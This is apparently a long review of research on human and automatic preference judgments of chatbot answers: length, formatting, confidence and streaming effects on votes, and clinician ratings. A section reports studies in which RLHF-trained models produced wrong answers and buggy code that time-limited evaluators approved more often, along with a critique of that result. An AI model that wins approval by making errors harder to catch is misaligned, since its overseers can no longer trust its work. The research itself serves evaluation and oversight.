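A French government arena, compar:IA, provided an unplanned test of how much votes depend on the text. It opened in October 2024 and is widely used in schools and universities. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe its visitors as unpaid volunteers who do not need an account. Voters can also explain their votes by ticking labels such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect".

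In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor typed an opening prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly either had the model write a new answer or showed a stored one. New answers appeared on the screen bit by bit. Pauses were supposed to make stored answers appear gradually too, but a bug shortened the pauses. Half of the stored answers were complete within 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers.

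In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 1,005 votes from conversations in which at least one answer could have come from storage. An answer was 25.8 percentage points less likely to win when the site showed a stored version than when the model wrote a new one for the same prompt.

The stored answers were not worse. Visitors had voted on 265 of the texts in both forms, and the same text won 57% of the time when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. When it appeared at once, visitors were also 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Since the wording was identical, these labels are a poor guide to what was wrong with an answer.

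Chen and colleagues suggest that people may give credit for work they can see being done, or may find text easier to follow when it arrives at a readable pace. The votes are consistent with either explanation. Part of the penalty may come from the contrast with a rival answer that is still being written. But stored answers also got fewer thumbs-up when both answers in a conversation had appeared at once, so contrast cannot explain all of it.

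The effect may differ in size in ordinary use. Ten prompts made up 62% of the answers that could have come from storage, and many prompts were as simple as asking for the capital of France. The comparison of identical texts is also less reliable than the main result, because different visitors saw each version and were not randomly assigned to it. But the two approaches give similar estimates, and controlling for length or formatting could not account for a difference between two copies of the same text.

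The site's data also bear on Scale AI's suggestion that people take a long wait as a sign of thought. Heavy traffic slowed some answers on compar:IA regardless of their content. Across 324,029 conversations, Chen and colleagues found no detectable advantage for slower answers and ruled out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points per doubling of the wait. The advantage of slow answers on SEAL Showdown may therefore reflect which models are slow and what they write.

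### Correcting an automatic judge

LMSYS cited a correction to a test called AlpacaEval as a precedent for style control. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than human voters, compares a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model. The model's score is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers its answer. Unlike a public arena, the test is quick and cheap enough to run repeatedly while developing a model.

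Longer answers easily raised the judge's scores. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against its own answers by definition. Its score rose to 64.3% when its instructions asked for as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when they asked for concise answers.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices, with terms for the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated each score. The baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the same three sets of instructions. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers climbed 20 places.

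The corrected score estimates what GPT-4 Turbo would prefer if the answers were equally long, so it reflects an automatic judge's preferences rather than people's. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

The length correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the improvement could be partly chance (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, it suggests that AlpacaEval's automatic judge favored longer answers more than Arena's voters did. The voters may also have favored longer answers, and Arena's ranking would still reflect that preference because Arena had not yet introduced style control.

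Dubois and colleagues also foresaw that a developer could abuse the correction by cutting short every answer its model was likely to get wrong. Those answers would lose because they were bad, but the regression would attribute the losses to their length and compensate for it. To discourage this, the team limited the size of the length term.

### When length carries content

Arena's formula can make a similar error without anyone trying to exploit it. Suppose one chatbot tells the television shopper which set to buy, and another adds 150 words giving the resolution of all three sets, copied correctly from the manufacturers' pages. She votes for the longer answer because it contains what she needs. If votes like hers are common, the length coefficient grows, and style control then gives models less credit for looking up specifications. That deduction would be fair if the 150 words were padding,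 but the word count is the same either way.

LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced the method. It gave the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. It described the analysis as observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials.

The coefficient could also understate how much people like length for its own sake. If models tend to ramble when they do not know the answer, long answers will often be poor, and some will lose for that reason. Experiments that rewrite an answer while keeping its content deal with both problems more directly.

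The coefficient is also an average over voters who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 frequent Arena voters. With Bradley–Terry scores, these individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, and the paper concludes that the overall ranking misrepresents most individuals. But some of these voters had cast only 25 votes on a field of 20 models, which is two or three appearances per model. Rankings based on so little data would look nearly random even if everyone had the same taste. With Elo scores, which start every model at the same rating and adjust it after each vote, the average correlation was 0.43. People surely differ in how much detail they want, but these figures do not show by how much.

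Even a perfect estimate of how length affects votes would not show whether voters would stand by their choices. Two visitors might each vote for the longer of two answers about a product. One chooses it because it mentions a warranty, and is glad of that when the product fails. The other chooses it because it looks thorough, and later finds the extra paragraphs useless. Arena records the same vote for both, and style control discounts both by the same amount, although only the second visitor would want to take the vote back.

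Arena has started to use some evidence collected after people first read a response. Its Agent Arena leaderboard, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as whether people download the resulting file, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. These signals are likely to reflect more experience of the work than a vote does, because they come from what people do with it. But someone can download a file before checking what is in it.

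### The case for counting style

Lambert writes that style is "intertwined with what the information is", and he disagrees with treating it as a contaminant, which the name "style control" can suggest. He points to *Sapiens*, a popular history that became a bestseller by retelling existing stories well. Meta's Llama 3 models did very well on Arena in 2024, which he attributes to a personality that was more fun, succinct and clever than that of other models at the time. This case also shows that the style voters reward is not always long-winded. Lambert argues that if training makes a chatbot more enjoyable to use, its users have gained something.

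Formatting can be useful in the same way. Someone installing a program has to look back and forth between the instructions and another window, and numbered steps help her find her place again. She might value the list more after using it than when she voted. Extra length can also help. Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a model from March 2024 that climbed ten places on Arena after further training on preferences. Its answers had become longer, but in a way he thinks helped the people rating them.

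He does not defend length in general. He writes that long answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who are judging quickly, and that many models trained on preferences have gained far more on automatic tests like AlpacaEval than on Arena. He therefore approves of length corrections because they remove the reward for padding.

To show what preference training does, he prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, from the same family of models before and after that training. The first is four paragraphs of plain prose. The second is longer but contains similar information, with a numbered list and bold labels, then a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges. A student who wants an overview to revise from might prefer the second and keep preferring it. Someone who finishes both may notice that the second took longer to read and contained much the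 same information.

A person choosing a chatbot for daily use has reason to look at the uncontrolled ranking, because she will be reading the headings and jokes along with everything else. A company that strips out a model's formatting to fit the output into its own page template would do better to consult the style-controlled ranking.

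## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

When a long answer wins a vote on Arena, the voter may have preferred it for its length or for the content the extra words added. An experimenter can separate these explanations by writing a second version of an answer that differs in only one style feature, then asking people to choose between the two. If both versions have the same content, a consistent preference must be due to the style.

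Suppose a chatbot gives the television shopper the resolutions of three sets, once in a paragraph and once in a bulleted list. On Arena, the two versions would come from different models, and one model might have got the figures wrong. In the experiment, both versions contain the same figures, so accuracy cannot explain her choice.

Researchers call the second version a counterfactual, because it stands in for the answer she would have seen if only the style had been different. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

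$$\text{ATE} = E\left[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\right]$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is a response with the feature, $Y(0)$ is the same response without it, and $R$ is the judge's score. Vote data contain only one of the two versions, so analysts have to compare responses that also differ in other ways.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two responses contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54% of the time. But when the researchers added jargon to existing answers, people preferred the jargon version only 21% of the time. Writers who know a subject tend to use its terms, so in ordinary data jargon probably comes with better answers. The questions and raters also differed between the two sets, which may account for some of the gap.

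### When a rewrite changes something else

Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it sometimes changes more than it was asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, asked GPT-4o to change whether film reviews began with a vowel, which should not affect their quality. In one review, GPT-4o replaced the opening words "My girlfriend" with "An ex-girlfriend", which also changed the meaning. It corrected spelling mistakes too, without being asked.

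Those corrections were enough to produce a false result. The team had added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then scored the reviews with a reward model. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the spelling, and the new version scored −5.6. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers a review's score by 2 points.

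The team corrects for this by having the model rewrite its own rewrite to restore the original feature. The second rewrite began with a vowel again, kept the corrected spelling and scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as it should. Neither rewrite needs to match the original. In the other review, the girlfriend becomes an "ex-girlfriend" in both rewrites, so the error does not favour either one.

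The correction works if the model makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and if their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under study. Changing the length can easily violate the first condition. A model may add the price of each set when it lengthens the shopper's answer, then delete the prices when it shortens the answer again. The two versions then differ in facts as well as length, and rewriting twice does not correct for this. Someone has to read the pairs to check for such changes, and Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

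### Padding, jargon and structure

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite to compare people with reward models. They took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed in length, jargon or structure. A further set of pairs, based on questions that expressed an opinion, differed in how far the answer agreed with the user. The team recruited raters through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Three raters judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Four reward models judged the same kinds of pairs. The figures are how often each group preferred the version with more of the feature:

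| Feature | People | Reward models (average) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Structure | about 90% | about 90% |
| Agreement with the user | about 50% | slightly lower than people |

People rejected most of the longer versions, although longer answers tend to win on public arenas. This suggests that arena voters were rewarding at least some of the content of the extra words. But GPT-4o's longer versions could be hard to read. In the paper's example, a ten-word sentence about exercise grows to 41 words, and stronger muscles become "muscular fortification". The longer version also adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. A rater might reject it for its wording or choose it for the advice, so the choice would not be a reaction to length alone.

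The raters also disagreed with one another about length. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three raters agreed on only about one pair in six, less than the one in four expected if they had chosen at random. The majority votes are still evidence against a general preference for padding, but they are little evidence of what any particular reader wants.

Raters had to justify each choice in writing, which arena voters don't have to do. As in the jam experiment, this may have favoured reasons that are easy to put into words, such as "too wordy", and made raters harsher on long answers than they would have been if they had only clicked a button.

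The preference for structure is much clearer. However, the instruction for removing structure printed in the paper's appendix is a copy of the one for removing agreeable language. If GPT-4o received that instruction, the two versions may have differed in friendliness as well as layout. More likely, someone pasted the wrong text into the appendix.

The team also tested vague answers, which mention many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. The questions were mostly about language-processing research and required specialist knowledge, so three of the authors did the judging. Their choices can't show whether ordinary readers would notice the vagueness.

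### Confidence and errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how confident responses sounded. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, rather than rewriting finished text. One instruction asked for an uncertain tone, "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and another for an authoritative, persuasive one. The models also wrote versions in simple language, in complex language and with no special instruction. Prolific workers rated 1,500 responses in all.

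On a scale from 1 to 5, assertive responses averaged 3.84 for overall quality, responses without a special instruction 3.75, and cautious ones 2.95. The instruction to be cautious changed the content as well as the tone, so the low score can't be attributed to tone alone. Workers marked 24% of the cautious responses as refusals, compared with 3.5% of those written without an instruction. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model instructed to be cautious replied that it knew little about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A reader who wanted to make sloe gin would mark that reply down whatever its tone.

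The results on factual errors are harder to dismiss. The three authors checked about 60 responses of each kind themselves, and excluded refusals from the comparison. The table gives the share of responses in which each group reported a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Workers | Authors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found more errors in the assertive responses, while the workers found fewer. The cautious responses were often shorter and made fewer claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. But that does not explain why the workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which contained the most. The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60p per pair however carefully they checked.

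The samples are small, and the authors acknowledge that their own checks are not an impartial standard. Studies that plant known errors avoid the second problem.

Workers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from their general impression of a response. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that belonged to a different request. Workers were more likely to mark such a response as factually wrong, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall opinion first and let it influence their other answers. If so, a confident tone could make a response seem more accurate.

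Even errors that workers reported had a modest effect on ratings. When a separate group scored overall quality, a factual error lowered the score by about 0.35 points out of five, compared with 0.95 for a refusal.

### Telling people they are wrong

Some changes of tone may be improvements. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers selected 100 replies that answered yes, half written by Reddit users and half by language models. Models then rewrote each reply to be more receptive without changing its verdict, for example by acknowledging the asker's point of view, saying what the two sides had in common, or softening a claim with "I think".

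Each of 200 participants from Prolific judged five pairs, after saying whether they thought the asker was in the wrong. They rated the receptive version of a Reddit user's comment 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 points for replies by language models. Participants also expected askers to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, and would rather take their own problems to whoever wrote those versions.

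Length could not explain these gains. The rewrites added an average of 6.5 words to the Reddit comments and removed 0.6 from the models' replies. The team also fitted

$$\Delta Y = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta\text{Words} + \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta Y$ is the difference between the two ratings, $\Delta\text{Words}$ is the difference in length, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length does not account for. The constant $\alpha$ estimates the gain when both versions are equally long. It was 1.51 for the Reddit comments and 0.14 for the models' replies, almost the same as before.

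Sympathy for the asker could not explain the result for Reddit comments either. Participants who thought the asker was in the wrong gave the rewritten comments an even larger advantage (1.66 points). Among the same participants, the estimated gain for the models' replies was 0.12 points (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.28), so there may have been no gain.

The difference between the two sources is probably due to how rude the originals were. One comment in the team's wider collection tells a parent to "Grow up and be a damn parent." Removing that kind of remark is a bigger change than making a polite chatbot reply slightly more considerate, and it can also change the substance. The team's automatic check counted a verdict as unchanged even if a firm "you're in the wrong" had been softened to a mild one, so participants may have preferred some rewrites for their gentler criticism. The team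 also notes that the rewrites may simply have read more smoothly.

Another part of the paper shows why rewriting a finished answer is safer than setting the tone in advance, as Hosking's team did. Isley and colleagues measured whether models blamed askers less when the models read the story in the asker's own words instead of a neutral retelling. A score of 0.5 means no lean either way, and higher scores mean more leniency towards the asker. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, scored 0.47. Instructing it to be receptive raised its score to 0.56. When it answered first and revised the tone afterwards, it scored 0.48.

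### What automatic judges add

Automatic judges, meaning reward models and language models that compare answers, can favor a feature more strongly than people do or favor different features. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took several small models' answers to arena prompts, selected those with a particular formatting feature, and removed it to make 200 pairs per feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the feature in about 90% of pairs for bold text, 87% for links, 87% for emojis and 76% for lists. A judge indifferent to formatting would prefer that version in close to 50% of pairs for each feature.

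The paper measures human preferences with arena votes instead of these edited pairs. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones, and lists appeared in 39% and 32%. Emojis and links were about equally common in both, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people do not share GPT-4's preference for them. But only about one arena answer in a hundred contained either, so the votes are weak evidence for this conclusion. As usual with such votes, the winning answers may also have been better in other respects.

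The automatic judges differed widely. Skywork-Critic chose the version with emojis 97% of the time, while the reward model FsfairX chose it 15% of the time. A developer who swaps one for the other could get a very different chatbot, even if people's preferences about emojis have not changed.

Reward models can learn such preferences from very little data. Zhang's team trained one on comparisons without lists, and it chose the list version 51% of the time. Adding comparisons in which the list won, equal to 0.7% of the training data, raised this to 77.5%. A slight preference among human raters could therefore become a strong one in a reward model trained on their judgments.

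Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to undo this by training their reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was labelled worse. After training against length, jargon and vagueness together, the reward models' preference for length fell from 60% to 45%, and for jargon from 48% to about 23%, close to the figure for people. Training against structure, however, slightly increased the models' disagreement with people, because people liked structure.

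Language models acting as judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

### Length and information

GPT-4's liking for long answers turns out to be mostly a liking for detail. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divided the quality of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$ into two parts:

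$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is desirability, which covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. $H$ is information mass, which usually grows with length. The formula is a sketch, not meant for calculation, because $D$ is a probability and $H$ is measured on a different scale.

To test the idea, the team pasted the same GPT-4 answer three times. This tripled its length without adding information, and the tripled answer lost to the single copy more often than it won. Long answers full of loosely related details also lost. Comprehensive answers, written at the team's request, beat ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. The judges were language models, mainly GPT-4, so these results do not show that people react the same way.

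The team measures information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how much of a response one could not predict from the instruction. Information mass also differs from useful information, because an invented screen resolution can be as unpredictable as a real one.

Hu and colleagues also proposed AdapAlpaca, a variant of the AlpacaEval test that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead of correcting the scores afterwards. They used both tests to measure how much preference training had improved TÜLU 2, a family of open models. The models improved on both, but by more on AlpacaEval, so some of their apparent progress on that test came from writing longer answers. One drawback of matching lengths is that a model gets no credit for answering well in fewer words.

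Length may also affect reward models less than it appears to. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length with double rewrites than with a simple comparison of long and short responses, and suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. The results in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* fit this fairly well, since the reward models chose the longer version only 60% of the time. Their choices differed from people's largely because people disliked the padding.

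### Style that helps and style that only signals quality

A bulleted list might help the shopper find the set with 8K sooner, or she might treat it as a sign of quality, rating the answer higher because it looks organised even though she would have found the set just as quickly in a paragraph. Either could explain the strong preference for structure in Bharadwaj's experiment.

Measuring how well people use each version would tell these apart. An experimenter could time how long readers take to find a figure, test what they remember, or see which television they choose. In their experiments with human raters, Bharadwaj, Hosking and Isley collected ratings, choices and error reports, but did not test whether a change of style left readers better informed or led them to act more wisely.

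Hosking's results on assertiveness are the best evidence of a misleading signal. Workers reported fewer factual errors when the wording was confident, even though confident wording doesn't help a reader check a fact. Jargon is a less clear case because GPT-4o was instructed to write for a technically proficient audience, while the raters were members of the public with ordinary questions. An engineer might find the same terms quicker to read and more precise.

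Receptive wording might help if it makes people more willing to accept that they behaved badly. Isley's participants predicted that it would, but they were bystanders to the quarrels, and the study did not track whether the askers apologised.

An experiment could test why readers prefer lists by varying the task. If lists help people find things, readers should value them most when looking something up and least when reading an answer from start to finish. The experimenter could also ask readers to choose again after using both versions. A preference based only on tidy appearance should then weaken.

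## Tests in which the right answer is known

When a question has an answer that can be looked up, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, researchers can measure how far quick judgements go wrong without asking the same raters to judge again later. Experts with plenty of time first settle which answers are correct, and the researchers then count how often people in a hurry approve a wrong one. The experts' verdict stands in for the judgement that the hurried raters would presumably reach if they could check everything. This method doesn't work for questions with no answer to look up, such as whether a list is better than a paragraph.

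This assumes that people want the correct answer above all. That is a safe assumption about the shopper, but less so about a programmer, who might knowingly prefer a clear program with one small bug to a correct one that she can't follow.

### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. They distinguished the oracle reward $R^*$, which is whether an output is correct, from the human reward $R^{\text{human}}$, which is how a person with limited time judges it. They also defined $R^{\text{train}}$, the score used in training, which usually comes from a reward model. They suspected that training could raise human approval while leaving correctness unchanged.

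In the reading task, a small language model, Llama 2 7B, answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, another small model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

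The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read the whole passage, so the evaluators could do little more than search it for the relevant part. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and the team didn't tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

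For the reading task, the team trained one model with a reward based on Arena votes and another with a reward based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests. This was a fair imitation of how evaluators worked, because a pilot study had found that they wrote simple tests, and only 2.4 per program on average.

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely moved:

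| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate counts both approving a wrong output and rejecting a correct one. The false positive rate counts only the first kind of mistake:

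$$\text{false positive rate} = P(\text{evaluator approves} \mid \text{output is wrong})$$

In the first row, evaluators approved about 47 of every 100 wrong answers before RLHF and 70 after it. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions that the model got wrong both times, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the second row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

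The evaluators put no less effort into judging outputs produced after RLHF. Those on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

RLHF had changed the outputs in ways that made errors harder for evaluators to catch with their usual checks. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The programs had also become harder to read. In one case, evaluators quickly found the fault in a clearly organised program from before training, which passed 58.3% of the official tests. They missed the faults in a tangled program from after training because it passed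 every test they wrote, though it passed only 26.8% of the official ones.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the team's code and found that the reading model was given only the first few hundred tokens of each passage. When they checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, the text was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. When a model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, there is little way to raise the score except by sounding persuasive.

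They then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, but supplied full passages, used a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from supplying the full passages.

Wen's team replied to the criticism in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real people with limited time can't check a long article either. The original paper doesn't make this clear. A table in its appendix doesn't list the passage among the reward models' inputs, but it also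 omits the passage for the reading model, which did see part of it.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, at least for the reading task. It weakens the programming result less. Roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions were cut short, and a cap on length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models got better at both tasks and evaluators' false positive rate rose much less. Both sides can agree that a lot depends on whether the reward distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

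How the persuasive answers came about matters less for assessing how well people judge. Evaluators who could consult the passage still approved about two thirds of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unclear how well evaluators would have judged the better-trained model's answers.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers related evidence but is not a replication. It reports that satisfaction ratings rose after RLHF, with more than 80% of a model's responses receiving the top rating, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language also became more common. It does not measure how often evaluators mistook a wrong answer for a right one.

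### Planted errors, crowd workers and experts

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) planted mistakes in model answers. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length and the kinds of error, and corrected the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions. Crowd workers, 377 in all, compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. An "expert" was someone with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whether or not they specialized in the subject of the question.

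Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo scores, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how many points each fault cost compared with a correct answer of about 100 words:

| Fault | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 |
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 | 67 |
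| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 |

Crowd workers penalized an answer nearly twice as much for being short as for containing several major errors, while experts penalized shortness about half as much as major errors. In win rates, this means crowd workers would choose the correct answer over the one with major errors about 59% of the time, and experts about 83%.

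Noticing these errors did not take specialist knowledge. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of yoga and flute-playing. Some crowd workers probably clicked without reading, since the site only made them wait 20 seconds before submitting. But random clicks bring all the scores closer together and don't favour long answers over accurate ones, so the choices that weren't random must have depended more on length than on accuracy.

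The crowd workers might have noticed the errors and not minded them. To find out, Wu and Aji had people rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. Crowd workers still scored short answers with major errors at 955 for accuracy and short correct answers at 963, so it seems they mostly had not noticed the errors.

Experts were better judges but not a reliable standard. They preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one, with an expected win rate of about 65%. This preference may be sensible, because the minor errors were things like an invented name, and the short answer contained less advice. Experts also spent only about two minutes on each pair, and with 200 pairs spread over 12 kinds of answer, chance could have affected the results considerably. Agreement was 0.08 between experts and crowd workers and 0.09 between experts and GPT-4, on a scale where 0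 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Programmers who could look things up

Someone who knows the subject and has a search engine should catch more mistakes. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. They first checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions, which took about 216 hours of work. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and unnecessary text in 77%. They used the free version of ChatGPT at the time, based on GPT-3.5, so these figures are out of date.

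Twelve programmers, mostly students, then judged pairs of answers, one from each source, in the same text format. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. All of them ran some of the code. They could also search the web, but they could not use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT.

Participants failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so picking among its answers at random would have produced a wrong one about 63% of the time. With so few participants, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance.

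Seven of the twelve said that logical, thorough and easy-to-read explanations had led them to believe wrong answers. Six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between how well the programmers knew a topic and whether they missed errors in answers about it, but the sample is again too small to rule one out. The programmers most often missed errors that were laborious to check, such as those that required running the code or reading long documentation. Today's chatbots make fewer simple mistakes, and their remaining mistakes may well be the kind that are laborious to check.

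### How much is the clock to blame?

None of the three studies varied the time evaluators had while keeping everything else the same, so we can't tell whether haste caused these failures. Wen and colleagues gave every evaluator on the reading task three minutes. The people who decided the right answers had no time limit, but they were also different people, and several of them judged each question. Wu and Aji's experts may have done better than the crowd workers because they took longer, were better educated or took the job more seriously.

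Time pressure can't be the whole explanation. Wen's evaluators had the same three minutes before and after RLHF, but made more mistakes afterwards. Kabir's programmers had about four minutes per question and could use a search engine and run the code, but still missed about two in five errors.

Researchers could easily test the effect of time directly by randomly giving evaluators three or thirty minutes for the same set of outputs and comparing their false positive rates. If the longer limit reduced the rate from 70% to, say, 10%, then paying evaluators to take their time would solve most of the problem. If the rate fell only to 50%, evaluators would need other help, such as a critique that points out possible errors.

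### Clinicians who gave both votes and safety scores

In medicine, mistakes can have serious consequences, and the judges can be real specialists. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 pairwise comparisons of AI answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made the comparisons without knowing which model had written which answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe answers.

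The votes and safety scores therefore came from people, and there was no answer key. A clinician who overlooks a dangerous dose may vote for the answer and score it as safe. She may also give a higher safety score to whichever answer she likes, much as Hosking's raters seemed to let their general impression affect their judgements of accuracy. The data show whether clinicians' votes match their scores, but either could be wrong.

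Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. Their own figures, from about 5,200 comparisons with complete scores, suggest something milder. The table compares how a clinician scored the answer she preferred with how she scored the other one:

| Criterion | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 42% | 4% |
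| Accuracy | 61% | 37% | 2% |

When clinicians saw a difference in safety, they nearly always voted for the safer answer. The team is right to count ties as votes that carry no safety signal, but many ties must have been between two acceptable answers.

The team also tested how well different properties predict the votes, using the measure

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell(\hat{\beta})}{\ell_0}$$

where $\ell(\hat{\beta})$ is the log-likelihood of the votes under the fitted model and $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood without any predictors. A value of 0 means that the properties don't help at all, and 1 means perfect prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together gave 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness, which the team calls surface features, gave 0.59. All the features combined gave 0.73, much less than the sum of the two groups, so they overlap heavily. Calling completeness a surface feature is also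 questionable, because an answer that leaves out a drug interaction is incomplete and unsafe for the same reason.

Even when the judges were clinicians, the answers they preferred were longer on average. Yet clinicians gave a failing score for accuracy to 50% of the longer answers and 24% of the shorter ones. Length may not be the cause, since a complicated case calls for a longer answer and gives a model more chances to go wrong. Answers to longer case descriptions also failed more often.

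The evidence that popular models are less safe is weaker still. The most popular model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18% of ratings, compared with 7% for the second most popular, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But across the 12 models in the paper's main table, the correlation between popularity and this failure rate is about −0.06, or practically none. The paper reports a correlation of −0.61 beside a chart of the same two quantities, but the table doesn't support that figure. The models also answered different questions. Those that could read images had to interpret heart tracings, where almost 90% of answers failed, so their failure rates would look worse even if they were no less safe than the others.

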